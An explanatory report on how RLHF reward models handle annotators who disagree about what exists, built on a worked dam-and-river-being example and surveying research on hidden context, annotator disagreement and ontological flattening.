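# Value learning when people disagree about what exists

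## What it means to disagree about what exists

In preference learning, a machine learning system learns what people want from the choices they make between options. Its best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train chatbots to give answers that people like. The usual mathematics assumes that everyone is comparing the same outcomes and that people differ only in how much they value them. That assumption can fail when people disagree about what exists. For example, one villager may object to a dam because of a being that lives in the river, while a neighbour does not believe there is such a being. The two are then comparing different outcomes, even before they consider how much each outcome is worth.

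### Learning from comparisons

In RLHF, a person reads a question with two candidate answers and marks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives an example from PRISM, a collection of people's judgements on chatbot answers. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer. Developers ask for comparisons because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and because qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct text.

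The developers then fit a reward model, a function that gives each option a score, to the recorded choices. The standard rule that links scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, named after a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Each option i has a positive strength pᵢ, and a person prefers i to j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). If one writes each strength as exp(rᵢ), where rᵢ is the score, the rule becomes

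P(i over j) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function. Two options with equal scores each win half the time, while an option that leads by 1 wins about 73% of the time and one that leads by 2 wins about 88%. Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score changes no probability, as Nathan Lambert notes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Developers fit the model by looking for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). In practice the scoring function is a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number. A last stage of training rewards the chatbot for high-scoring answers and penalises it for drifting far from its starting behaviour.

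The scores have an interpretation in the theory of choice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the assumption that most of this work inherits from economics. It is that a person has a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is, and chooses to maximize its expected value. To allow for mistakes, researchers commonly suppose that the probability of a choice c is proportional to exp(β·E[U(c)]), where E[U(c)] is the expected utility of c and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options this is the Bradley–Terry formula again, and the score of an option is β times its expected utility. An expected utility is an average over outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Someone has to supply the list of outcomes before the average can be computed, and the formula has no term for that list.

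Most work on disagreement assumes that everyone shares the same list of what exists. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) defines reward learning as estimating a function from a given set of alternatives to real numbers. Even its personalised variant, low-rank reward modelling, uses the same basis functions for all annotators and varies only the weights each annotator gives them. The standard pipeline also assumes, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) spells out, that aggregating annotators' answers recovers the true signal when they disagree. Researchers have questioned this for some time. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) names semantic ambiguity, subjective interpretation and value pluralism as sources of disagreement besides plain error. A difference over what exists could go unnoticed under any of those headings. The choices alone may not expose it, since Saravanan, Salla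 and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices determine the average preference but not the make-up of the disagreement.

### Two senses of "ontology"

In philosophy, ontology is the study of what exists. It asks whether there are such things as numbers, holes or properties like redness, and many philosophers who work on these questions hold that each has a true answer. In computer science and modelling, an ontology is the set of entities, properties and possible outcomes assumed in a person's or model's description of the world. The rest of this report uses the modelling sense, so we can say that a villager's ontology includes a river being without deciding whether that being exists.

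A state space is the set of all situations a model can distinguish, and a world model is a state space together with beliefs about how its states arise, change and are observed. Two people have an ontological disagreement if they assume different sets of entities or outcomes. They have a value disagreement if they recognise the same outcomes but differ over how good or bad those are. If they share a state space and differ only over how probable its states are, they have an ordinary difference of belief.

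An example from robotics shows why ontology matters to preferences. Abdel-Keream, Bessler and colleagues (2023), in *We'll give you what you want*, ask what a person is choosing between when a robot offers coffee or tea. Neither drink exists yet, and a cup that nobody may drink from would satisfy no one, so they conclude that the options are hypothetical situations in which the person drinks one or the other. They define a preference as an ordering of descriptions of such situations. The situations must be otherwise alike, they add, since someone who prefers coffee to tea would otherwise have to prefer coffee in agony to tea in comfort. But whether two situations are otherwise alike depends on what one thinks is in them, so two villagers who vote on "the dam" may be ordering different descriptions under the same label.

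### The valley example

Suppose a dry valley can have a dam (D), a channel (C) or nothing (N). Everyone agrees that the water is worth 2 with the dam, 1 with the channel and 0 with neither. Ana's world model contains nothing else of value, but Ben's also contains a being in the river. Ben assigns harm to the being a value of −3, and he thinks the dam would certainly harm it and the channel would have a 1/6 chance of harming it.

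| Option | Water (Ana and Ben) | Chance of harm (Ben) | Expected cost of harm (Ben) | Ana's total | Ben's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam (D) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Channel (C) | 1 | 1/6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Nothing (N) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ana therefore ranks the dam first, then the channel, then doing nothing. Ben ranks the channel first, then doing nothing, then the dam. If we use their totals directly as Bradley–Terry scores, Ana picks the dam over the channel about 73% of the time, and Ben picks the channel over the dam about 82% of the time.

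The example leaves open who is right. The being might be a rare animal that Ana has never heard of, a spirit, or a creature whose capacity to suffer is in doubt. Ana's ranking ignores a real harm if the being exists, and Ben would give up water for nothing if it doesn't. The arithmetic is the same whether or not it exists, and a system learning from both of them usually has no independent way to check who is right.

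### Four ways to differ

Ana's totals of 2, 1 and 0 could come from several states of mind, and what one should do about the disagreement depends on which of them she is in.

A person who has never conceived of a being in the river is unaware of the possibility, which differs from believing that the being does not exist. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that the chlorofluorocarbons in spray cans would rise to the stratosphere and destroy ozone there. A shopper who had not heard of this compared two cans by price and smell and had no opinion on what they did to the ozone layer, whereas the chemists would also have considered that effect. Manufacturers soon contested the hypothesis, but they were no longer unaware of it, because denying a possibility requires understanding it. For the same reason, unawareness of a possibility rarely lasts once people argue about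 it.

Neglect is also easy to mistake for unawareness. A New Zealand committee considering an application to mine the seabed looked at bio-physical effects but not, in the words of E-Tangata's *Face up to tikanga Court of Appeal to EPA*, at "the underlying metaphysical realities". The Court of Appeal held that the committee should have addressed kaitiakitanga, the relationship of guardianship between the tribes and the sea. Māori had identified the interests at stake, so the committee can hardly have been unaware of them. It left them out of its assessment without necessarily denying anything.

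Ana may instead have heard of the being and believe it doesn't exist. New Zealand has had public disputes of this kind over taniwha, beings that in Māori tradition live in rivers, lakes and the sea. Te Ara's *Taniwha today*, an entry in the national encyclopedia, describes two from the early 2000s. The Ngāti Naho people objected to a highway that would destroy the lair of the taniwha Karutahi, and the road agency agreed to reroute part of it. At Ngāwhā, in Northland, local groups feared that a new prison would impede the taniwha Takauere. Daniel Jackson reported in the *New Zealand Herald* that objectors told the commissioners the works would dam Takauere's stream and drain the land around it. For anyone whose ontology contains no taniwha, the works would only dam a stream. The regional council refused consent. According to Scoop's *We the youth of Nga Puhi demand* (2002), the Environment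 Court ruled in April 2002 that the council was wrong to refuse on Māori cultural and spiritual grounds, and the High Court later upheld the decision to allow the prison.

Yet that hearing included ordinary disbelief as well as denial. Wira Gardiner, a cultural expert who gave evidence for the government, told the court that farm pollutants and earlier mining were likelier than the prison to degrade the mauri, or life spirit, of the water and land, the *NZ Herald* reported. He did not dismiss the mauri, and he used the objectors' own terms to discuss what was likely to harm it. A villager in the valley could take a similar position, sharing Ben's ontology, his cost of 3 and his view of the channel, but putting the chance that the dam harms the being below one half. That villager would prefer the dam to the channel and so vote as Ana does, despite having Ben's world model. Cultural Survival's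 *Court rules in favor of prison despite Maori protests* explains the protest by the hot springs' curative reputation and their place in local history, both of which a person with no belief in taniwha can recognise.

People disagree in a similar way about whether insects have experiences. Their disagreement can be read as one side denying that a certain property is there at all, or as an open scientific question to which a careful person assigns a probability. In the second reading, both sides already share an ontology and need only evidence.

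A third possibility is that Ana and Ben divide the same matter into different units. Ana counts water, fish and villagers; Ben may count a single living river that includes the villagers. In 2024 the Environment Court blocked a landfill on Te Rae o Te Papa, a mountain of the Ngāti Hako people. The elder Napa Otimi told Waatea News, in *Novel argument wins landfill reprieve* (2024), that the decision reflects their belief that the hapū (the kin group) and the environment are not separate. On that view, the landfill would not affect the hapū from outside, as it would a neighbouring community, and listing the land and the people separately misdescribes the harm. A critic could answer that everybody sees the same mountain and Ngāti Hako just value it more.

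The dispute over the status of the human embryo is even harder to classify. Both sides can agree on the facts about every cell. Some people say the dispute is about whether a person exists yet, others say it is about where to draw the boundaries of a person within a continuous process, and others say it is about the moral importance of an organism that both sides agree exists. The two sides also tend to disagree about which description is correct.

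Finally, Ana may accept everything Ben assumes about the being and the risk to it, but not mind if it is harmed. Her cost of harm is 0 where his is 3, and they disagree only about values. Papakura District Council's plan to turn a tidal inlet into a lake raised a dispute of this kind, because the lake would serve water sports but the loss of habitat would affect birds. All parties could recognise boats and birds, and had to weigh them. But the court's decision against the plan, as Anne Gibson reported in the *New Zealand Herald*, also rested on the finding that the wairua, or spirit, of the water would decay, and not everyone's ontology includes wairua.

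A decision-maker who does not share a belief can still take into account that other people hold it. Ana could learn that the dam would distress Ben and count his distress against building it. Her world model would then include Ben's feelings but not the being. Ben thinks the harm to the being would be just as bad if he never heard of it, so his distress and that harm need not be equal in size, or even occur together.

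### Whether all of this is only a difference of belief

The strongest reason to doubt that ontological disagreement is a separate subject is that every case of it might be a difference of belief within one large state space. Suppose the space includes everything either villager recognises, so the river holds a being in some states and not in others. Ben gives the states with a being a probability of 1, and Ana gives them 0. Suppose Ana also agrees that harming the being would subtract 3 from an option's total. Her total is then 2 − 3 × 0 = 2 for the dam and 1 − 3 × 0 = 1 for the channel, as in the table. Probabilities and utilities account for the whole disagreement, so a theory that already has both seems to need nothing more.

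The argument is most convincing for denial. Someone who has considered Takauere and rejected him may well just be assigning his existence a probability of zero, or close to it. The argument is less convincing when Ana is unaware of him, because the modeller enters the zero for a question she has never asked herself. Where people divide the world into different units, the large space needs pieces small enough for each side to rebuild its own units from them. Ngāti Hako might reasonably object that starting from separate pieces favours the landfill company's view.

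Whether disagreements about what exists differ from disagreements of belief or value depends on how the theorist represents them, so inspecting the disputes alone cannot settle the question. A theorist who allows only one state space, with probabilities and utilities on it, will find only differences of belief and value, because the formalism cannot represent anything else. Giving each person a separate state space lets the theorist tell the cases apart, but makes the theory more complicated. The complication is worthwhile only if Ana would at some point behave differently if she had never thought of the being than if she ruled it out or did not care about it. Her choices among the dam, the channel and nothing cannot show this, since she scores them 2, 1 and 0 in all three cases. Only other options or new information could reveal a difference.

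## What comparison data reveal about the source of a disagreement

A developer who wants one reward model for the whole valley would collect comparisons from both villagers and fit a single set of scores to the combined data. With two people and three options, the calculation is short enough to do by hand.

### One set of scores for Ana and Ben

With the villagers' totals as Bradley–Terry scores, Ana prefers the dam to the channel with probability 0.73 and Ben with probability 0.18. If they give equal numbers of answers and the developer doesn't record who gave each answer, the recorded rate of preference for the dam is the average, 0.46. The rates for the other pairs are averaged in the same way.

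| Comparison | Ana | Ben | Pooled record | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam over channel | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Dam over nothing | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Channel over nothing | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.66 |

Only the gaps between scores matter, so the developer can fix the score of doing nothing at 0 and look for a score d for the dam and c for the channel. At the best fit, the win rates that the model predicts for an option add up to the same total as its recorded win rates. That gives two equations, in which σ is again the logistic function:

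σ(d − c) + σ(d) = 0.46 + 0.57

σ(c − d) + σ(c) = 0.54 + 0.68

The solution is about d = 0.39 and c = 0.65, so the reward model ranks the channel first, the dam second and doing nothing third. Neither villager holds that ranking, since Ana puts the dam first and Ben puts it last. The scores also contain no information about the being, so anyone who saw only the scores would conclude that people in the valley mildly prefer channels.

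The model fits too well for the developer to easily notice that something is wrong. The predictions in the last column are each about 0.02 away from the record, and a standard statistical test would need roughly 700 comparisons of every pair to have even a 50% chance of detecting the misfit.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies hidden context, which is anything that affects people's answers but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the criterion the annotator applied. The paper proves that when there is hidden context, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by their Borda count, the average rate at which an option beats the others, provided that the developer samples all pairs equally often. In the valley, the channel wins 61% of its comparisons, the dam 52% and doing nothing 37%, and the fitted scores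 follow the same order.

The Borda count, an old voting rule, can differ a great deal from the average of people's utilities, because a vote shows which answer someone prefers but only weakly reflects how much is at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which spares the majority a small annoyance but deprives the minority of information they may need to afford college.

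Comparison data can hide a harm that only a minority recognises in the same way. Suppose three-quarters of the valley's residents are like Ana and a quarter are like Ben, and Ben puts the harm to the being at 30 instead of 3. The average total is now −5.5 for the dam, −0.25 for the channel and 0 for doing nothing, so the dam is worst. Yet the dam wins 60% of its comparisons, the channel 50% and doing nothing 39%, and the fitted model ranks the dam first. Ben already votes against the dam almost every time, so increasing the harm further would hardly change the data.

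The developer shouldn't necessarily average the totals instead. If there is no being, Ben's −28 for the dam measures a loss that will never happen, and an average would let it outweigh the value of everybody's water. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also prove that no method can always recover the order of the average utilities from comparisons with hidden context, however many comparisons it has.

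### Ben and Cleo

A third villager, Cleo, shares Ana's ontology, with no being in the river, but values an undisturbed river for its own sake. She assigns −3 to the disturbance from the dam and −0.5 to the disturbance from the channel. Her totals are therefore −1, 0.5 and 0, the same as Ben's, so she is as likely as Ben to choose either option in every pair. Ana has an ontological disagreement with Ben and a value disagreement with Cleo, but the pooled record and the fitted scores would be the same if Cleo took Ben's place.

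We could construct a match like the one between Ben and Cleo with other numbers too. When the list of options is fixed, a person's choices can depend only on one total for each option, and many combinations of an ontology and a set of values add up to the same totals. For anyone who avoids the dam because of a being, we can describe someone who avoids it equally often for reasons that Ana would recognise.

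The difference appears when the villagers consider a new option. Suppose someone proposes performing a rite before building the dam. The rite costs nothing, and Ben believes it would keep the being from harm. Ben's total for this option is 2, because he gets the water without the harm. Cleo's is still −1, because the rite leaves the river just as disturbed. Ana's is 2, the same as for the dam without the rite.

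| Comparison | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dam with rite over nothing | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Dam with rite over channel | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Dam with rite over plain dam | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The new option, the dam with the rite, beats the channel 77% of the time in a valley of Anas and Bens, but only 46% of the time in a valley of Anas and Cleos. A developer with comparisons of only the three original options would have the same data from both valleys, and so would train the same reward model for both. That model would rank the new option against the channel the same way in both valleys, so it would be wrong about one of them.

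The comparisons do not determine how the model would score the dam with the rite. A reward model built from a language model might ignore the words about the rite and give the option the plain dam's score of 0.39. It would then predict that the option beats doing nothing 60% of the time, which is close to the true figure of 57% in the valley with Cleo but far from the 88% in the valley with Ben. A model pretrained on many texts about river spirits might make a different prediction, but the difference would come from those texts and not from the villagers' comparisons.

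So the source of a disagreement matters for how a reward model generalises, even where it doesn't affect the comparison data. The developer can ignore the source if the valley will only choose among the three original options, but a reward model is meant to score answers that nobody has judged yet.

A single question about the rite would separate Ben from Cleo, but the developer could only think of it by already knowing about the being and what protects it. The developer could also ask both of them for their reasons, but then their answers would reveal the source of the disagreement and the comparisons would add little. Methods that infer beliefs and values together from people's behaviour also need choices where the candidate explanations would lead to different behaviour.

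### What richer feedback can recover

Perhaps the trouble is that the feedback contains too little information, since annotators are anonymous and must pick one of two options. Saravanan and colleagues work out what such feedback cannot determine and what two improvements would add. For a given pair, each person's preference is measured as their chance of choosing the first option minus their chance of choosing the second. The average of this difference over people is μ, and the variance of the difference between people is τ, which Saravanan and colleagues call persistent disagreement. α is how often people would decline to choose if they could, because of a tie, a refusal or a sense that the options can't be compared. The analysis rests on the assumption that someone forced to choose in such a case tosses a fair coin.

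The recorded choices determine only μ. They are compatible with any τ and α that satisfy α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ². A pair that splits 50–50 could come from people who each answer at random (τ = 0, α = 0), from two camps that always choose opposite options (τ = 1, α = 0), or from people who would all rather not answer (τ = 0, α = 1). For the dam and the channel, Ana's number is 0.46 and Ben's is −0.64, so μ is −0.09 and τ is 0.30, but from the pooled rate of 0.46 the developer could tell only that τ lies between 0 and 0.99.

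The developer can recover τ by asking the same people twice. Two answers from different people, drawn at random from the pool, conflict more often than two answers from one person, and the gap between the rates is exactly τ/2. In the valley the two rates are about 50% and 35%, which gives the correct value of 0.30. The calculation requires the second answer to be independent of the first, given who is answering. People who remember their first answer will tend to repeat it, which makes the disagreement look more persistent than it is. Letting people abstain reveals α directly. Saravanan and colleagues tested their estimators only on artificial data built to match the theory, so the estimators' performance with real annotators is unknown.

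With repeats, then, the developer would learn that the valley contains a lasting division and not just careless voters. But replacing Ben with Cleo leaves τ at 0.30, because the two would give the same answers on both occasions. Saravanan and colleagues similarly note of their own measure that persistent disagreement may reflect enduring differences in values or hidden differences in how people interpret the task. They also prove that when two situations produce the same distribution of data, any test based on those data must be wrong at least half the time in one of them. The same reasoning applies to Ben and Cleo, even if the developer knows their names and lets them abstain.

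More detailed answers do not help either while the options stay the same. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) studies annotators whose preferences differ in unrecorded ways. According to Saravanan and colleagues' summary of the result, pairwise choices are not enough to work out the mixture of preferences, but richer answers such as rankings can be. A ranking of the dam, the channel and doing nothing could separate Ana from Ben, but Ben and Cleo would rank them alike. A personalised reward model, with separate scores for each villager, would give Ben and Cleo the same scores and make the same prediction about the rite for both.

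Another approach keeps the anonymous comparisons and changes the model. In distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, the model gives each option a spread of possible scores instead of a single number. In one version it outputs a mean m and a standard deviation s, and the chance that option a beats option b is

Φ((m_a − m_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A wide spread marks an option on which hidden context makes a large difference. To sum up a whole dataset, the researchers compute r², the share of all variation in scores that the visible features of the options account for. Suppose such a model recovered Ana's and Ben's totals perfectly. The dam would have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the channel would have 0.75 and 0.25, and r² would be only 0.11.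 The developer would know that something important was missing and that it mainly concerned the dam.

They tested the method on a public dataset in which raters had judged half of the comparisons by how helpful and honest the answers were, and the other half by how harmless they were. When they trained on only one half, r² was 0.89 or 0.77, depending on the half. When they mixed the halves without labelling them, it fell to 0.53, a sign that the model was missing some criterion the raters had used. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. A distributional model did so 13% of the time when each answer was scored by the low end of its predicted range of scores, and its accuracy on helpfulness was only slightly lower (66% against 68%).

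Scoring options by the low end of the spread would also protect Ben, because it would count heavily against the dam. It would protect Cleo equally, because her totals produce the same spread. For the dam with the rite, the right spread is zero if the other villager is Ben and wide if it is Cleo. A model that applied the plain dam's spread to this option would therefore block it even when both villagers, Ana and Ben, want it.

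### Why feedback on texts hides the problem

In the valley, it is fairly easy to see that Ana and Ben are evaluating different things, because the options are physical works that affect a river. Such a difference is harder to see when annotators compare chatbot responses, because both read the same words and so seem to be comparing the same two outcomes.

That is close enough for some judgements, such as whether a sentence contains a spelling mistake, which depends very little on one's ontology. But suppose a user asks whether the village should build the dam. One answer covers the cost and the water supply, while another covers both and adds a paragraph on how to avoid harming the being. Ben may think the added paragraph is the most useful part, because he imagines what would happen to someone who followed the shorter answer. Ana may see it as padding, or as something the chatbot made up.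 The reward model receives the two texts and the choice, but not what either annotator thought would follow from the advice. Siththaranjan and colleagues would call those expectations hidden context. They mention a similar case, in which annotators interpret the labelling instructions differently and so judge by different criteria without anyone recording it.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined two collections, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Annotators' preferences diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories, none of them specific to disagreement about what exists. They often assigned more than one category to a pair. Verbosity was the most common, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2.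 In one example, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and one answer was 356 words long and the other 53. The remaining categories are format, aesthetic taste, complexity, underspecified tasks, errors, and four that concern safety, the chatbot's capabilities and refusals to answer.

None of the ten categories is a difference over what exists. Underspecified tasks come closest, and account for about a fifth of the divided pairs in each collection, but that category covers requests with two valid readings. Ana and Ben can read the question about the dam the same way and still disagree about what would happen in the river. Their dispute over the longer answer could easily end up under verbosity. It could also end up under errors, which includes hallucinations (things a chatbot makes up), but to use the errors category, somebody has to decide whether the thing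 described is real.

The absence of an ontological category is weak evidence that people rarely disagree about what exists. The prompts in these collections include requests for a refried bean recipe and a comparison of two styles of hot pot, which give people little occasion for such disagreement. Three of the researchers also independently labelled a new set of pairs, and their agreement on the causes was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). The categories are useful for describing visible differences between answers, but a reader cannot always tell from two texts what an annotator had in mind.

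Broader classifications have the same gap. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on disagreement in language data, divides the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the annotators. The annotator sources include moral values, personality, demographic groups and inconsistency. Xu and Jurgens recognise that people can interpret the same text in systematically different ways, and cite a study in which members of a community labelled gang-related language differently from academics. Some of those labels may have depended on people or events that the academics had never heard of, which would make them cases of unawareness. Xu and Jurgens classify them as effects of group identity, and a model that predicts labels from group membership could reproduce the difference without representing what the community members knew.

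Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reward models can identify contested pairs. Bradley–Terry models gave the winning answer about as large a lead on divided pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed, even when trained on every individual judgement. Using the size of the lead to pick out divided pairs worked slightly worse than guessing. Distributional models did slightly better. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the version by Siththaranjan and colleagues reached 0.55 on MultiPref, and Zhang and colleagues' own variant reached 0.62. It can therefore be hard to detect a disagreement with a reward model, let alone identify its source.

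*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic doubt about whether these records are evidence of what people value. It argues that some annotations express no settled preference, drawing on decades of survey research which found that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, often forming a view on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. In the PRISM collection, one annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone had scored an identical answer at least 15 points apart, and judged that the annotator had no real preference in 25 of them. Because they selected these cases for inconsistency, the proportion is weak evidence about annotations in general.

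Answers from people with no settled view about what exists make ontological disagreement harder to find. A person who has never formed a view on river beings must still choose an option, and the choice looks like a mild preference. Feedback gathered mostly in cities could contain many such near-neutral answers about a river. Someone who is unsure whether there is a being might favour a dam when the question mentions only water and oppose it when the question mentions the being, and a developer could attribute the change to carelessness. Removing inconsistent annotators can also alter the results substantially. Ghafouri and colleagues found that it reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts in PluriHarms, a collection of harm ratings. They leave open whether it would produce better reward models.

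Ben and Cleo would pass any test of consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues describe annotators who understand "helpful" as informative, emotionally supportive or actionable, and who each apply their own meaning reliably. Asking them again would only confirm that their preferences are stable. To detect the different meanings, the researchers recommend interviewing annotators about how they understand the criteria, or checking statistically whether a question works differently in different groups. Where annotators understand a word differently, the developer can rewrite the instructions, but even with clearer instructions, Ben's world model would still include the being and Ana's would not.

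### Comparing how people represent things

Psychologists have proposed measuring the difference in representation directly. *Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky et al., 2024) distinguishes misalignment, where people represent the same thing differently, from divergence, where they reach different judgements about it. Divergence is the distance between judgements, such as the gap between the probabilities two people give to a claim.

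Their main example is the dispute between Galileo, who placed the sun at the centre of the universe, and Pope Urban VIII, who placed the earth there. They disagreed completely on that question, but early models of both kinds predicted very similar positions for the planets. Someone who asked the two men only about the date of the next eclipse would have concluded that they agreed. Ben and Cleo likewise seem to agree as long as nobody mentions the rite. More data would not have helped the astronomers if both sides could explain it, as they could explain why the stars look the same size all year. But the two theories made different predictions about the cycles of Venus, so observing those cycles could provide evidence for one theory over the other.

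To measure misalignment, a researcher asks each person to rate how similar items are, two at a time, and puts the ratings in a table. The more closely two people's tables correlate, the better aligned their representations. The method is known to miss differences that don't affect the ratings. Two people could have different experiences of every colour and still produce identical tables, provided that both find red closer to purple than to green. Oktar and colleagues consider this harmless, because people with the same structure of similarities can communicate and work together. It might not be harmless in the valley, where Ben's being and Cleo's undisturbed river could lead them to group the options in the same way. Their tables would then match even though they have different things in mind.

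Misalignment also covers more than ontological disagreement. In another of their examples, two people disagree about which institutions develop vaccines, but each trusts the institutions they have in mind, so both agree that vaccination should be compulsory. Both accept that universities and companies exist, and they differ only over what causes what. A low correlation between two tables therefore shows that people organise a subject differently, but not that one of them recognises something the other does not.

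Oktar and colleagues extend the distinction to chatbots. They think RLHF reduces divergence, because it trains a model to give answers that people judge favourably, but may leave misalignment in place. They cite an experiment in which language models read ambiguous crime stories and judged which of two suspects was guilty. The models tended to choose the one from the group that stereotypes associate with crime, although their training had taught them to denounce such bias. A reward model could similarly match Ben's choices while representing him as someone who likes undisturbed rivers.

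Nobody has yet used similarity ratings to separate people like Ben and Cleo, but a researcher could try. If the cards covered only the dam, the channel and doing nothing, the two could well produce the same table. If the researcher added a card for the dam with the rite, Ben would probably place it some way from the plain dam, because he thinks only the plain dam harms the being, while Cleo would put the two dams together. As with the comparisons, the researcher would have to learn about the rite before writing the card. A card for the being itself would raise another difficulty, because Ana would have to rate its similarity to other things without believing it exists.

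## Who sets the categories in which feedback is collected

Before anyone in the valley compares two options, someone has to decide which options to show, which criteria people should use to judge them and which answers the form will accept. If all of those decisions leave out the being, Ben cannot report the harm he expects, however carefully the developer analyses his answers. One team in Montreal spent two years working out its criteria with residents, and its published methods show how much of what people say can still be missing from the data a model learns from.

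### From 634 concepts to one label

*LIVS* (Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset for teaching an image generator what residents want from an inclusive public space. The team worked with 30 community organizations. In six workshops, 28 participants looked at pairs of pictures of existing public spaces and described their reactions, which yielded 634 concepts, such as lighting, seating and signs in several languages. Merging similar concepts reduced the list to 35. Participants then ranked and refined those in another workshop and 34 interviews, arriving at six criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity.

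Merging categories can obscure an entity. A ramp still clearly belongs under accessibility. A resident for whom a square contains something sacred could perhaps put it under inclusivity, which the team defined to include support for cultural or religious needs, but the same rating would also cover multilingual signs. The workshops also started with pictures, so they probably favoured things a camera can record.

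To produce images for comparison, the team then collected 440 scene descriptions from participants and about 2,910 more from the language model GPT-4o. The image generator Stable Diffusion XL drew up to 20 pictures for each description, and a program kept the four that differed most. Annotators could therefore prefer only what the generator could draw. The same limit applies to text. Haghighi, Landay and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ontologies in Design* that RLHF and similar methods usually restrict evaluators to a small set of ready-made answers. If neither answer about the dam mentions the being, Ben has no way to ask for one that does.

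Eighteen participants made the comparisons. Each screen showed two images and three of the six criteria, chosen at random, because people in a trial had found six at once too difficult. For each criterion, the annotator moved a slider towards the better image. Annotators were instructed to leave it in the centre if neither image fitted the criterion or if both fitted it equally well, so two different judgements produced the same mark. They were also instructed to judge only the space and disregard any people or animals in it. This may have stopped some annotators from marking a square down because of who was sitting there, but it also excluded relevant information, since the team's definition of safety lists "active presence" among the signs of a safe place. If Ben's being were an animal, a similar instruction would rule out his main reason for opposing the dam. Annotators could explain their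 judgements in an optional comment box, but comments did not count towards their quota.

After cleaning, the team had 35,510 comparisons for training, and a later evaluation brought the total to 37,710. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a generator on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs without a separate reward model. DPO needs one winner per pair, so Mushkani and colleagues reduced each slider position to left or right, ignored neutral answers, and chose the winner by majority vote across the criteria that a single annotator had rated.

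A vote of this kind can reverse someone's preference. Suppose Ben compares the dam with the channel on drinking water, irrigation and the safety of the being. He favours the dam on the first two and the channel on the third, so the training label records that he prefers the dam, although by his own totals he prefers the channel, at 0.5 against −1. Ana would favour the dam on both kinds of water and leave the third slider in the centre, which produces the same label. The training data would therefore show Ben and Ana agreeing, even though the list included the being and Ben reported the harm. Pairwise labels on a fixed set of options already fail to distinguish Ben from Cleo, and this procedure would fail to distinguish him even from Ana. The result also depends on how finely the developer divides the criteria, since Ben's votes would tie if water were a single criterion.

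In the evaluation, annotators preferred the fine-tuned generator in 700 comparisons and the original in 300, and gave a neutral answer in about 1,100. (These counts match the total of 2,100 in Mushkani's later dissertation, *The urban right to AI* (2026), but the original paper reports 2,200.) The fine-tuned images had clearer walkways and seating, but ramps, tactile paving and multilingual signs appeared inconsistently. In one example, the researchers asked for a shopping mall with wide aisles and ramps, and a version trained only on accessibility added more stairs. Neutral answers were most common for inclusivity and diversity. The slider positions cannot show why, but the team suggests that some annotators may have had balanced preferences and others may not have seen the relevant difference, since interviewees said that subtle or symbolic elements did not always stand out.

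Most annotators leaned towards the fine-tuned model, but the two who joined after the workshops that set the criteria did not clearly prefer it. The researchers suggest that people less involved in the earlier discussions may judge the results differently. That would make sense if the criteria best fit the people who wrote them, though two annotators are far too few to establish this.

### Ontological flattening

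Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, uses the term "ontological flattening" for turning contested or local meanings into a restricted technical category that people treat as neutral and find hard to challenge. The diagnosis requires four conditions:

1. The original concept depends on its context or history, or people contest it.
2. The AI system fixes the concept as a restricted category, a proxy, a rule for combining answers, a metric or a benchmark target.
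3. Disagreement, uncertainty, abstention or context disappears, turns into noise or becomes unavailable to anyone who interprets the results.
4. The people affected have no real means of contesting or revising that choice, before or after the system is in use.

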